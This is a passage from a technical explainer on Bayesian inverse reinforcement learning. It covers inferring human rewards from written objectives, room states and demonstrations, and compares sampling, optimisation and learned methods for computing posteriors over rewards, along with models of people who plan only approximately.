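It then measures how well the adjusted parameters φ fit other demonstrations of the same task, and tunes θ to make this fit good on average over all the tasks. For a new task, the learner starts at θ and takes a few steps using one or a few demonstrations. These steps cannot move it very far, so rewards near θ act as if they had a high prior probability. Xu and colleagues reported that this method learned rewards from images in two domains with far fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. They assumed that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the same weakness as with the unusual driver.

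### Evidence in instructions and surroundings

The objectives people write down are also evidence about what they want, but they are easy to take too literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, which her objective doesn't mention, it drives through it.

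Their remedy is to assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let w be Alice's true weights, and let φ̃ be the feature totals (steps on dirt, steps on grass and so on) that a robot following her written objective would collect in that environment. Then

P(written objective | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

where β is how good she is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule turns this around:

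P(w | written objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The term Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every objective Alice could have written. On maps without lava, every objective produces a lava total of zero, so the lava weight cancels and its posterior is the same as its prior. This calculation gives the robot a rough estimate of how Alice feels about grass and shows that it has no information about how she feels about lava.

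In simulations, the robot drew samples from this posterior and planned for the worst of them, and it avoided lava far more often than a robot that took the objective literally. This also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when Alice's objective relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other robot's inference problem was harder because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was. A drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

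Alice could reduce the uncertainty by writing objectives for more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate objective for each environment, and the robot combines them into one posterior. She then doesn't need to find a single formula that works everywhere. The method assumes that the objectives are independent given her true reward, so if she overlooked the same thing in every environment, the robot would treat each omission as separate evidence.

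A robot can learn about a person's preferences before anyone gives it an instruction, because the room that person has been living in already reflects them. Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov pointed this out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), where a robot has to reach a door and the shortest path goes through a vase. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. A basket of apples beside a tree is evidence of something she actively wants, because collecting apples takes effort.

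The method treats the current state s₀ as the end of an unseen history. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in that state:

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(history | R), over histories that end in s₀

The method assumes that Alice followed the Boltzmann model, and it searches for the reward that makes the observed state s₀ most probable. Suppose a careless person has a 5% chance of breaking a vase each time she walks past, and a careful person never breaks it. After 50 passes, a careless person's vase would be intact only 8% of the time, so finding it intact raises the probability that Alice is careful from 50% to 93%. If the vase stands in a corner and she has passed it only once, the probability rises only to 51%.

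The inference needs a good model of what would have happened otherwise. Shah and Krasheninnikov assumed that the robot knew exactly how its small grid world worked. The state of a room can also mislead the robot. If Alice's room is messy because she had no time to tidy it, the robot would infer that she doesn't mind the mess.

When Alice then asks the robot to tidy up, her request and the state of her room suggest different preferences. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied such conflicts in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Multiplying the two likelihoods works when both models of Alice are right, but if one is wrong, every candidate reward gets a low likelihood from at least one source, and the posterior may favour a reward that neither source supports. They recommend falling back on a broader distribution.

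Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books flights. The hypothetical options cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice says she wants the fastest flight, but in the past she has usually bought the cheapest. If the assistant averaged the reward weights inferred from her statement and from her past choices, it would confidently book the five-hour flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would instead keep some probability on rewards that favour each of the four flights, and have the assistant ask her. They add that if the assistant will later act in a new environment, the distribution has to include her true reward, not just one that produces the right behaviour in the old environment.

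### Language models as a source of priors

All these priors leave out most of what people know about each other, such as the fact that hardly anyone carrying a hot drink across a room cares how close it gets to an apple. Large language models have learned a lot of this common knowledge from text, and researchers have begun to use them to add it to the prior. In 2024, Andi Peng and colleagues used a language model to propose the relevant features from a description of the task.

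The most recent test, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee over a cluttered surface. In each task, four features matter to the simulated person, such as the distance to a laptop, and four are distractors, such as the distance to an apple. After only ten demonstrations, the usual Bayesian method gives some weight to distractors because they happen to correlate with what the person did. Merker and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each feature was to be irrelevant. The robot then used a zero-mean Gaussian prior for each feature's weight, with a narrower prior for features judged more likely to be irrelevant.

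This change alone helped the robot learn the true reward from fewer questions, though the full method helped more. A Gaussian prior is also safer than deleting the feature, because enough contrary evidence can still move the weight away from zero.

However, the test is fairly easy. Bananas and soup cans are plainly irrelevant to carrying a utensil past a stove, and the simulated people never had unusual tastes. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, but they gave the robot the correct list of relevant features, so that study did not test the language model. A prior from a language model is in effect a prior about typical people, so it has the same weakness as the population of drivers. The simulations cannot measure how often it would fail, because the simulated people all care about typical things.

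### When the true reward is missing from the prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward function with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the person does. Modellers usually exclude reward functions this way by accident. For example, if the modeller never gave the learner a feature for tolls, every reward function that involves tolls has probability zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their method also depends on having a candidate close to the true reward. If their robot represented terrain only by its colour values, and its reward had to be a weighted sum of those values, probably none of its candidates would be close enough.

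*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner has to explain the pushes with the features it has, so it will infer a wrong preference about one of them.

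They proposed to have the robot infer the rationality parameter at the same time as the reward. They call it β, and it plays the part of α in the Boltzmann model:

P(R, β | behaviour) ∝ P(R, β) × P(behaviour | R, β)

If some candidate reward explains the behaviour well, high values of β get more posterior probability. If none does, the behaviour looks random under every candidate, so the inferred β is low. The robot can treat a low β as a warning that its list of candidate rewards may be missing something.

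Suppose a driver cares only about tolls, but the learner's model includes only road length. If the short road has a toll on half of her trips, she takes that road on 12% of those trips and 88% of the others, or half of all trips. Her choices look random under the learner's model, so the estimate of β falls towards zero, although her choices are quite predictable from the tolls.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot responds to this warning by learning less from corrections it cannot explain. This greatly reduced unintended learning when the correction concerned something outside the robot's model, and did no harm when it concerned something inside the model. But the robot still doesn't find out what the person wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when the estimated β drops below a threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and starts learning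 a new feature from the person.

But a low β may mean either that the person is careless or that she is making systematic mistakes that the Boltzmann model doesn't cover. A high β doesn't guarantee that the model is right. In the original toll-road data, where the short road was always free, a model with only length fits perfectly, so β is high even though the model ignores tolls. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to get worse with richer sets of candidates, because a flexible model can nearly always explain a single input. They think the only solution is much more, and more varied, human input.

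Merker and colleagues deal with a related failure, in which the robot's list includes a feature that the person paid little attention to while teaching. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop but forget about the distance to the people nearby. The demonstrations then contain misleading evidence about that distance, and an ordinary learner treats that evidence as reliable.

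The robot first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those she neglected and those that are irrelevant, using the variance in the demonstrations to identify the neglected ones. It then summarises its posterior as a Gaussian, which it leaves unchanged for the well-taught features, flattens for the neglected ones and concentrates near zero for the irrelevant ones. The edited Gaussian is the prior for a series of questions in which the robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better. The robot picks the question with the largest expected reduction in its uncertainty. Because nearly all its remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, it picks pairs of movements that differ in those.

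In simulation, this recovered on average 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, and the largest gain was 30.8%. In the study with 12 human participants, using the edited prior and telling people which feature the robot was unsure about each improved the result, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

These explanations can also focus people's attention too narrowly. If people attend only to the feature the robot names, their answers contain no information about how to trade it off against the others, and in some simulations performance peaked early and then declined. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. A robot that wrongly marks a feature as neglected also discards good evidence about it. The participants worked with a correct sorting of the features, but a robot in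 a real kitchen would have to sort them itself.

The robot could ask the driver a targeted question, such as whether she prefers a short toll road or a long free one. It would learn more from her answer than from all her recorded trips, but it can only construct that question if tolls are already on its list of features.

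## Computing the posterior: sampling, optimisation and learned approximations

The observers in the bicycle example could work out the posterior by hand because they had only two candidate reward functions and each choice was over within half an hour. In a longer sequence of choices, the probability of an action also depends on what the person will do afterwards. So for each candidate reward function, an observer has to solve a planning problem to work out how someone with that reward function would behave before it can compute how probable the recorded choices are.

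### The cost of planning for every candidate

The simplest way to solve an MDP is to sweep through all the states again and again, each time updating the value of every action from the current values of the states it might lead to. Rawat and Rust put the cost of one sweep at about |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states. With 4 actions and 1,000 states, that is 4 million. If the observer makes 100 sweeps for each of 10,000 candidates, the total is

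4 × 1,000² × 100 × 10,000 = 4 × 10¹² operations

A computer that does ten billion operations a second would finish in about seven minutes. But 10,000 candidates allow only ten values for each of four reward weights, and each further weight multiplies the work by ten. With ten weights, the same computer would need nearly 13 years.

The number of states grows in the same way. A car's position and velocity in two dimensions make four variables, and 100 values for each variable give 100 million states. A hundred sweeps may also be too few. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so after 100 sweeps at most 0.003% of the initial error remains if γ = 0.9, but up to 37% may remain if γ = 0.99. Policy iteration, which alternates between computing the exact value of a policy and improving the policy, usually needs only a few rounds, but each round takes about |S|³ operations, or a billion for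 1,000 states. Planning takes much less computation when each state leads to only a few others, as on a road map.

With only a few weights, the observer can list the candidates on a grid, solve the MDP for each one, and apply Bayes' rule. The result is exact for those candidates but misses any narrow peak between two grid points.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the full list with a random walk among the candidates. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each candidate equals that candidate's posterior probability. Methods of this kind are called Markov chain Monte Carlo, and their version, PolicyWalk, works like this:

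1. Pick a random reward function R on a grid and find its best policy π.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid, R′, at random.
3. Compute the value of π under R′, and check whether any action would be better than the one π takes.
4. If no action is better, π is also optimal for R′. Otherwise, run policy iteration for R′, starting from π.
5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, posterior of R′ / posterior of R), or else stay at R. Go back to step 2.

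If R′ is more probable than R, the walk always moves there. If R′ is half as probable as R, the walk moves there half the time. The rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the total over all candidates cancels and the observer never has to compute it.

The savings come from steps 3 and 4. While the policy stays fixed, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the check needs only linear algebra. When the best policy changes, the new one usually differs only slightly from the old, and a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it.

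Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior and N states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), as long as the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If α stays the same, smaller rewards describe a person who chooses more randomly, although Ramachandran and Amir say the condition isn't really a restriction because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. If α and the largest reward both stay fixed, the bound behind their proof grows exponentially with N.

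The walk is also slow in practice, because each candidate is a neighbour of the last one and adds little new information. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) ran PolicyWalk on a grid world with 144 states in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It took 246 seconds to produce each effective sample, which is equivalent in information to one independent draw from the posterior. A thousand effective samples would take almost three days. Posteriors with two peaks are especially hard, because if the candidates between the peaks are very improbable, the walk may stay on one peak for the whole run and its output will not show that the other exists.

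### The most probable reward function

An observer that needs only one reward function can look for the one that maximises the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim searched for it by repeatedly changing the reward function in the direction that raises the posterior fastest.

Each of these steps may require computing a new policy, but the algorithm can sometimes reuse an old one. Every policy is optimal for a region of reward functions defined by a set of linear inequalities. If a step lands inside the region of a policy already computed, that policy is still optimal. Reusing policies this way made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

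The search may stop at a local peak that isn't the highest, unless the posterior's shape rules this out. Choi and Kim compared the MAP reward it found with the average reward from Ramachandran and Amir's sampler on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, using the same prior and likelihood for both. The MAP reward led to a better policy in all four comparisons with a Gaussian prior and in three of four with a uniform prior. Some of this gap may be sampling error, since the sampler converged much more slowly.

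### Maximum entropy IRL

Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also returns a single reward function. Among policies whose expected feature totals match the person's, it picks the most random one, because this adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. This is again the entropy version of Boltzmann choice. Rawat and Rust explain that finding the policy is equivalent to finding the reward weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Choi and Kim showed that the result is therefore a MAP estimate with a uniform prior.

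The gradient is simple:

change in weights ∝ observed feature totals − expected feature totals

Suppose the bus is worth 1 to the commuter, α = 1, and she cycles on 70% of dry mornings. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 1 for the value of a ride, which predicts cycling on 50% of mornings. The gradient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so with a step size of 1 the estimate rises to 1.2. The model now predicts 55%, so the next gradient is 0.15 and the estimate rises to 1.35. It settles at 1.85, where the model predicts 70%.

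When choices have later consequences, each optimisation step starts with a backward pass that solves the planning problem for the current weights. A forward pass then computes how often the resulting policy would visit each state, which gives the expected feature totals. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the optimisation problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. The 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment, such as whether the bus is late, which biased the model towards risky actions. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's choices.

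Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel extended the method to robot control in 2016. They used a neural network for the reward function, estimated the expected totals from sampled movements, and ran only a few rounds of planning between changes to the reward. These changes made large problems feasible, but the optimisation is no longer convex, and the gradient depends on samples from a policy that is not yet optimal.

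### Estimating the likelihood from other reward functions

The likelihood takes a lot of computation, but similar reward functions often have similar likelihoods. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this similarity to solve the planning problem for only a few candidates. A Gaussian process fitted to the results predicts the likelihood of untried candidates and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The algorithm then picks the candidate with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far, solves the planning problem for it, and updates the Gaussian process.

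This failed at first, because standard Gaussian processes assume that candidates have similar likelihoods only if their weights are close together. Adding 10 to the reward of every state moves a candidate far away but leaves behaviour unchanged. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore described each candidate by how it compares a recorded trajectory τ with random trajectories τ′ of the same length and starting point:

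ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))]

Adding 10 to every state's reward multiplies every term by the same factor, so ρ stays the same. Potential shaping also provably leaves ρ unchanged in the limit of long trajectories. With ρ, 30 solved candidates were enough to map the likelihood well in a 6 × 6 grid world, and the method found several reward functions that fit. However, a region the algorithm never tries may still contain a good explanation, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty about that region depends on its smoothness assumptions.

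Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid planning by using records from other tasks whose reward functions are already known. In a hospital, for example, clinicians' notes may state the aim of each treatment. To estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward function R, the method looks at what people with similar reward functions did:

P(s, a | R) ≈ Σⱼ K(distance from (s, a) to (sⱼ, aⱼ)) × K′(distance from R to Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(distance from R to Rⱼ)

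The functions K and K′ give more weight to closer records. A sampler can use this formula at every step without solving anything. Mandyam and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates on the true reward function and those equivalent to it as the amount of data grows, which they describe as the first guarantee of this kind for Bayesian IRL. With limited data, an estimate for an unusual candidate depends on training records that are not very similar to it. If the distance measures count dissimilar records as close, the method also fails to distinguish people who want different things.

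### Starting from Q-values

Going from a reward function to Q-values requires planning, but going the other way takes only one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

In the café example, going from home to the café had a Q-value of 1.9, and the ride from there to work was worth 1. The reward for going to the café is therefore 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.

Bajgar and colleagues' ValueWalk sampler avoids planning by proposing Q-values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards they imply, with a correction for the change of variables. These calculations are differentiable, so the sampler can also use gradients to make long moves that still have a good chance of being accepted. On a grid with 9 states, its samples matched PolicyWalk's. With 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, about 320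 times faster than PolicyWalk. A gradient-based sampler that proposed rewards took 18 seconds, so most of the remaining speedup came from avoiding planning.

ValueWalk still needed between 2 and 19 hours for simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. *Variational* methods are much faster because they replace sampling with optimisation. They take a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, and adjust its parameters to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar's 2021 method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes on the same tasks.

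AVRIL's posterior over rewards is far too narrow because the method uses a single estimate of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a small grid with a goal worth 10 and an unsafe square worth −30, and AVRIL's posterior gave both true values extremely low probability. On the control tasks, ValueWalk also reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uncertainty about Q-values. Its method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and a spread for each Q-value, along with the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, so the data can leave their overall level uncertain.

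QVIRL needs several approximations. It treats the maximum of several Gaussian variables as Gaussian, although it isn't. It also uses an approximate formula for the average choice probability over uncertain Q-values, and in large environments it compares the rewards with the prior only at a sample of states. It was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, and its tests included two Atari games. But its uncertainty estimates are trained only on the states in the data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding records of states that the expert never visited. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so when there are two separate explanations, it must either cover only one or spread over both and everything in between.

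### Training a network once

All these methods have to be rerun for each new person. *Amortised* inference instead trains a network on many examples so that it can produce a posterior for a new case almost immediately. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a self-driving car that meets another driver at an intersection and doesn't know whether she will turn left or go straight. This is an inverse game because each driver's best move depends on what the other does.

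During training, one network turns a recorded trajectory into a Gaussian distribution over latent variables, and a second network turns samples of those variables into possible goals for the driver. A game solver then computes how both cars would move if the driver had that goal, and training adjusts the networks so that the computed trajectories match the recorded ones. This doesn't require data on the driver's real goal. The second network can transform the Gaussian into a posterior over goals with two peaks.

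Training on 560 simulated encounters took about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer. Drawing 1,000 samples from the posterior then took about 7 milliseconds, since only the networks have to run. The training objective is a lower bound on how probable the data are under the model, and raising it pushes the approximate posterior towards the exact one on average. This doesn't guarantee a close approximation for a particular encounter, especially one unlike the training data. The prior also comes from the training data.

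### Two-step and model-free estimators

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found another way to avoid repeated planning. Their estimator measures how often people choose each action in each state directly from the data, instead of computing it. It then uses these frequencies to compute the expected feature totals after each action. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Q-values are a weighted sum of these totals, plus a correction for the hidden shocks. Finding the weights is then no harder than fitting an ordinary model of one-off choices.

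With ten features, this requires solving eleven systems of linear equations, each with one unknown per state. For 1,000 states, that is about 10¹⁰ operations, 400 times fewer than the grid of 10,000 candidates requires. However, errors in the measured frequencies carry over into the weights, and the frequencies are unreliable for states that people rarely visit. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by using the estimated weights to update the choice probabilities and then repeating the process. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as full planning.

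Some newer estimators don't need the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe one by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025), which learns the expected feature totals directly from recorded transitions by *temporal-difference learning*. This method adjusts each state's estimate to agree with what happened next plus the estimate for the following state. The estimate must be a combination of functions the modeller chose in advance, so a poor choice causes errors. A final stage removes much of the effect of errors in these first estimates.

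Another method from 2025, GLADIUS, uses one neural network for the Q-values and another for the expected value of the next state. Its error shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps and the amount of data, provided the networks can represent the true functions. It also requires a known reward for one action in every state. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can reproduce behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. Methods that learn from recorded transitions also assume that people's expectations matched what tended to happen, but the commuter overestimated how often the bus was late.

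| Method | Planning needed | What is guaranteed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | For every candidate | Exact for the listed candidates | Gaps between candidates |
| PolicyWalk | Small updates when the policy changes | Correct in the long run | Slow sampling, missed peaks |
| MAP by gradient | At each step, with some reuse | A local peak | Ignores all other explanations |
| Maximum entropy | At each step | Best fit, if the reward is linear in known features | Ignores uncertainty |
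| Gaussian process | For a few dozen candidates | Treats shaped rewards alike, for long trajectories | Untried regions |
| Kernel density | None during sampling | Converges as data grow | Too few similar training tasks |
| ValueWalk | None | Correct in the long run, in finite MDPs | Long running time |
| QVIRL | None | No bound on the error | Wrong shape, unvisited states |
| Amortised network | Only during training | None for a particular case | Cases unlike the training data |
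| Two-step | A few linear systems | Converges as data grow, if the model is right | Rarely visited states |
| Temporal-difference | None | Converges as data grow, if the model is right | Poor choice of functions, sparse data |

### When the posterior has two peaks

Relying on only the most probable reward function can lead to bad choices. Suppose an assistant is choosing a road for a driver, and thinks there is a 60% chance that she cares only about length and a 40% chance that she cares only about tolls. If it considers only the more probable case, it will pick the shortest road, whatever the toll. A medium-length road with a small toll would give her most of what she wants in either case.

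| Road | Value if she cares about length | Value if she cares about tolls | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with toll | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Long, free | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Medium, small toll | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An assistant that uses only the MAP estimate acts as if it were certain that the person cares about length, so it picks the short road. An assistant that uses the full posterior picks the medium road, which is better on average and never a very bad choice.

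The average reward function also gives the right answer here. Its weights are 1.2 for length and 0.8 for tolls, which make the medium road worth 1.6. Ramachandran and Amir proved in general that the best policy for the posterior's average reward has the smallest expected loss. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so averaging the rewards gives the same result as averaging the values.

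Choi and Kim argued against using the posterior's average reward, giving an example with five states in a row. There is a large reward at the right end and a small one at the left end. One action usually moves the person right, and the other always returns her to the left end. The best policy is to try to move right in every state, and the data showed her doing this. But under the average reward, the best action at the left end was to stay there. The MAP reward gave the correct policy.

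This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the expected loss over the whole posterior, not the loss under one particular true reward. The posterior in the example still gave a lot of probability to reward functions under which the person had made mistakes. If the observer had been sure she had made none, the average would have been safe, because Choi and Kim's inequalities define a convex region, and an average of points in a convex region stays inside it. The example therefore shows the risk of setting α too low.

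Averaging fails when the unknown quantity isn't the reward. If an oncoming driver will either turn left or go straight, the average of her two destinations is a place she will never go. An average reward also doesn't show how much the likely explanations disagree, so a system that uses only the average can't tell whether it should ask a question first.

Jain and colleagues measured the consequences in 1,500 simulated encounters. In the most dangerous ones, the other driver turned left and reached the intersection first. The car collided in 17.05% of these when it ignored the prior and used the goal that best fitted her movements, which was hardly better than the 17.83% when it picked a goal at random from the prior. Before she started to turn, many goals fitted her movements almost equally well, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. The collision rate was 0.78% with the MAP estimate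 and 0.0% with the full posterior.

Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the prior with the evidence, and using the full posterior eliminated the few remaining collisions. When the other driver went straight, the full posterior made the car slightly too cautious, and the MAP estimate was the most efficient. The simulated drivers chose their movements with the same kind of game solver that the network used in training, so these collision rates don't show how the car would perform around human drivers, who plan less exactly.

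## People who plan only approximately

An observer may approximate the posterior, for example by sampling or by training a network. The person being observed may also take shortcuts, by planning only a few steps ahead before acting. More computing power reduces only the observer's errors. Even an observer who computes the posterior exactly can infer the wrong preferences if the human model assumes that the person planned everything out when she didn't.

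### Two people, one move

Suppose a small maze contains an apple two steps to the left of the entrance and a peach four steps to the right, around a corner. A visitor leaves with the first fruit she reaches. One kind of visitor values a peach at 3 and an apple at 1, and another kind has the opposite preferences. Each kind either plans all the way or looks only two steps ahead, in which case she counts the right-hand path as worth 0. With α = 1 and no discounting, they behave like this:

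| Visitor | Value she sees on the left | Value she sees on the right | Goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers peaches, plans fully | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Prefers peaches, looks two steps ahead | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Prefers apples, plans fully | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Prefers apples, looks two steps ahead | 3 | 0 | 95% |

The short-sighted peach lover and the apple lovers usually turn left. An observer who uses the ordinary Boltzmann model assumes that every visitor plans fully, so each left turn multiplies the odds that the visitor prefers apples by e², about 7.4. After three left turns, an observer who started at even odds is 99.8% sure that the visitor prefers apples. An observer who thinks short-sightedness is as likely as full planning is only 80% sure.

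Adjusting α doesn't solve the problem. Even at α = 0, the Boltzmann model predicts that a peach lover goes left half the time, not 73%. In this model, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much value the person loses by it, not on how hard the better option was to find.

A second maze can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the peach is also two steps from the entrance, and the same visitor takes it. For the Boltzmann observer, this choice exactly cancels the evidence from one left turn in the first maze, so the odds return to even. The observer who allows for short-sightedness now puts the probability that she prefers peaches at 77%, because a short-sighted peach lover would probably have made both choices.

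### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled short-sightedness by stopping the usual planning computation after h rounds. The person then gives full weight to every reward within h steps and ignores everything later. At h = 1 she considers only the immediate reward, and as h grows she approaches a perfect planner. Someone who discounts the future heavily may also choose a smaller, earlier reward, but she does so because she cares less about later rewards, whereas the short-sighted planner doesn't look far enough ahead to find them.

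Short-sighted planning can make preferences easier to infer, if the observer models it correctly. In one driving example, a perfect planner drives the same way whether she prefers high or low speeds, so an observer can't infer that preference from her driving. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in her lane.

Chan and colleagues tested this and several other biases in 20 random environments with ten states each. The observer computed an exact posterior over 64 candidate reward functions from records of up to 30 actions. For all but one of the biases, the observer learned more at some setting than it did from a perfectly rational person. But this observer knew exactly which bias the simulated person had. An observer that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour.

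A fixed horizon also makes the model unrealistic in large environments. If there is no fruit within two steps, every direction looks equally good to the modelled person, so she wanders at random. Real people usually head in roughly the right direction and work out the details on the way.

### Planning, acting and planning again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model of this behaviour. The person has a goal, such as reaching a blue gem in a maze with locked doors, and proceeds like this:

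1. She draws a search budget, which is the number of states she will consider before acting. Medium budgets are the most common, and very large ones are rare.
2. She searches from where she is, mostly exploring states that look promising.
3. When the budget runs out, she follows her partial plan to the last state she considered.
4. When she reaches the end of the plan, or something unexpected happens, she goes back to step 1.

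"Promising" means a low total of the cost so far and a rough estimate of the remaining cost:

P(explore state s next) ∝ exp(−(cost to reach s + estimated cost from s to the goal) / noise)

The randomness is in her thinking, not in her movements. Once she has a plan, she follows it.

Their inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses a particle filter, which keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, that each combine a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After every move, guesses that predicted it gain weight and the others lose weight. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the algorithm discards low-weight guesses and copies high-weight ones. It extends a guessed plan only when the person has reached its end, so it never has to solve the whole planning problem for every possible goal.

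This lets the observer learn from plans that fail. In one maze, each key opens only one door, and reaching the blue gem requires opening more than one. The person walks past the door to the red gem, then uses her first key on a door near the blue gem, without realising that she should have collected two other keys first. She can no longer reach the blue gem, but SIPS correctly infers that she wanted it, which methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot do.

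Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two Boltzmann observers. One computed its policies by sampling states at random, and the other knew the person's whole path in advance and could concentrate its computing there. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three-quarters of the way along the path:

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
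|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Much of SIPS's advantage over the ordinary Boltzmann observer comes from needing less computation. In the gem maze, SIPS needed about 3 seconds to start, while the Boltzmann observer spent 55 minutes planning and still had no useful policy. With advance knowledge, the Boltzmann observer did better than SIPS on all four tasks by this measure, though no real observer has this knowledge. But SIPS became confident sooner. A few moves can be strong evidence for a plan if the person doesn't move at random, and halfway through the block task, SIPS gave the true goal a typical probability of 83%, compared with 29% for the Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge.

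The paths in these tests came from optimal planners and from the same limited planner that SIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded 30 paths from each of five people. SIPS ranked the true goal first for 79% of these paths in the gem maze and 73% in the block task. In a separate pilot study, eight people watched ten paths and judged what the person wanted. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS's probabilities and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge. The Boltzmann observer did badly when someone turned back, because it treated turning back as a random slip instead of a new plan.

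SIPS needs a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes this requirement by generating possible goals from what the observer sees. For example, if a block with an "i" is on top of one with an "n", the word "pink" becomes a candidate. Researchers still use the particle filter, sometimes without the limited planner. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the filter to predict when players of a treasure game would stop to watch another character. They treated the watched characters as near-optimal planners, which was reasonable because a computer controlled them.

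### Inferring how much someone thinks

SIPS assumes the same distribution of search budgets for everyone, but a chess master considers more than a beginner does. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, proposed to infer each person's budget together with the reward function. If b is the amount of computation someone does before a move, then

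P(action | state, R) = Σ P(b | person) × P(action | state, R, b), over all budgets b

The observer has to predict the action under every planning budget, but often doesn't need a separate run for each one. Many planning methods can stop at any point and give a usable answer, so one run covers all the budgets. For example, a search that goes 20 steps deep has already produced the answers for depths 1 to 19.

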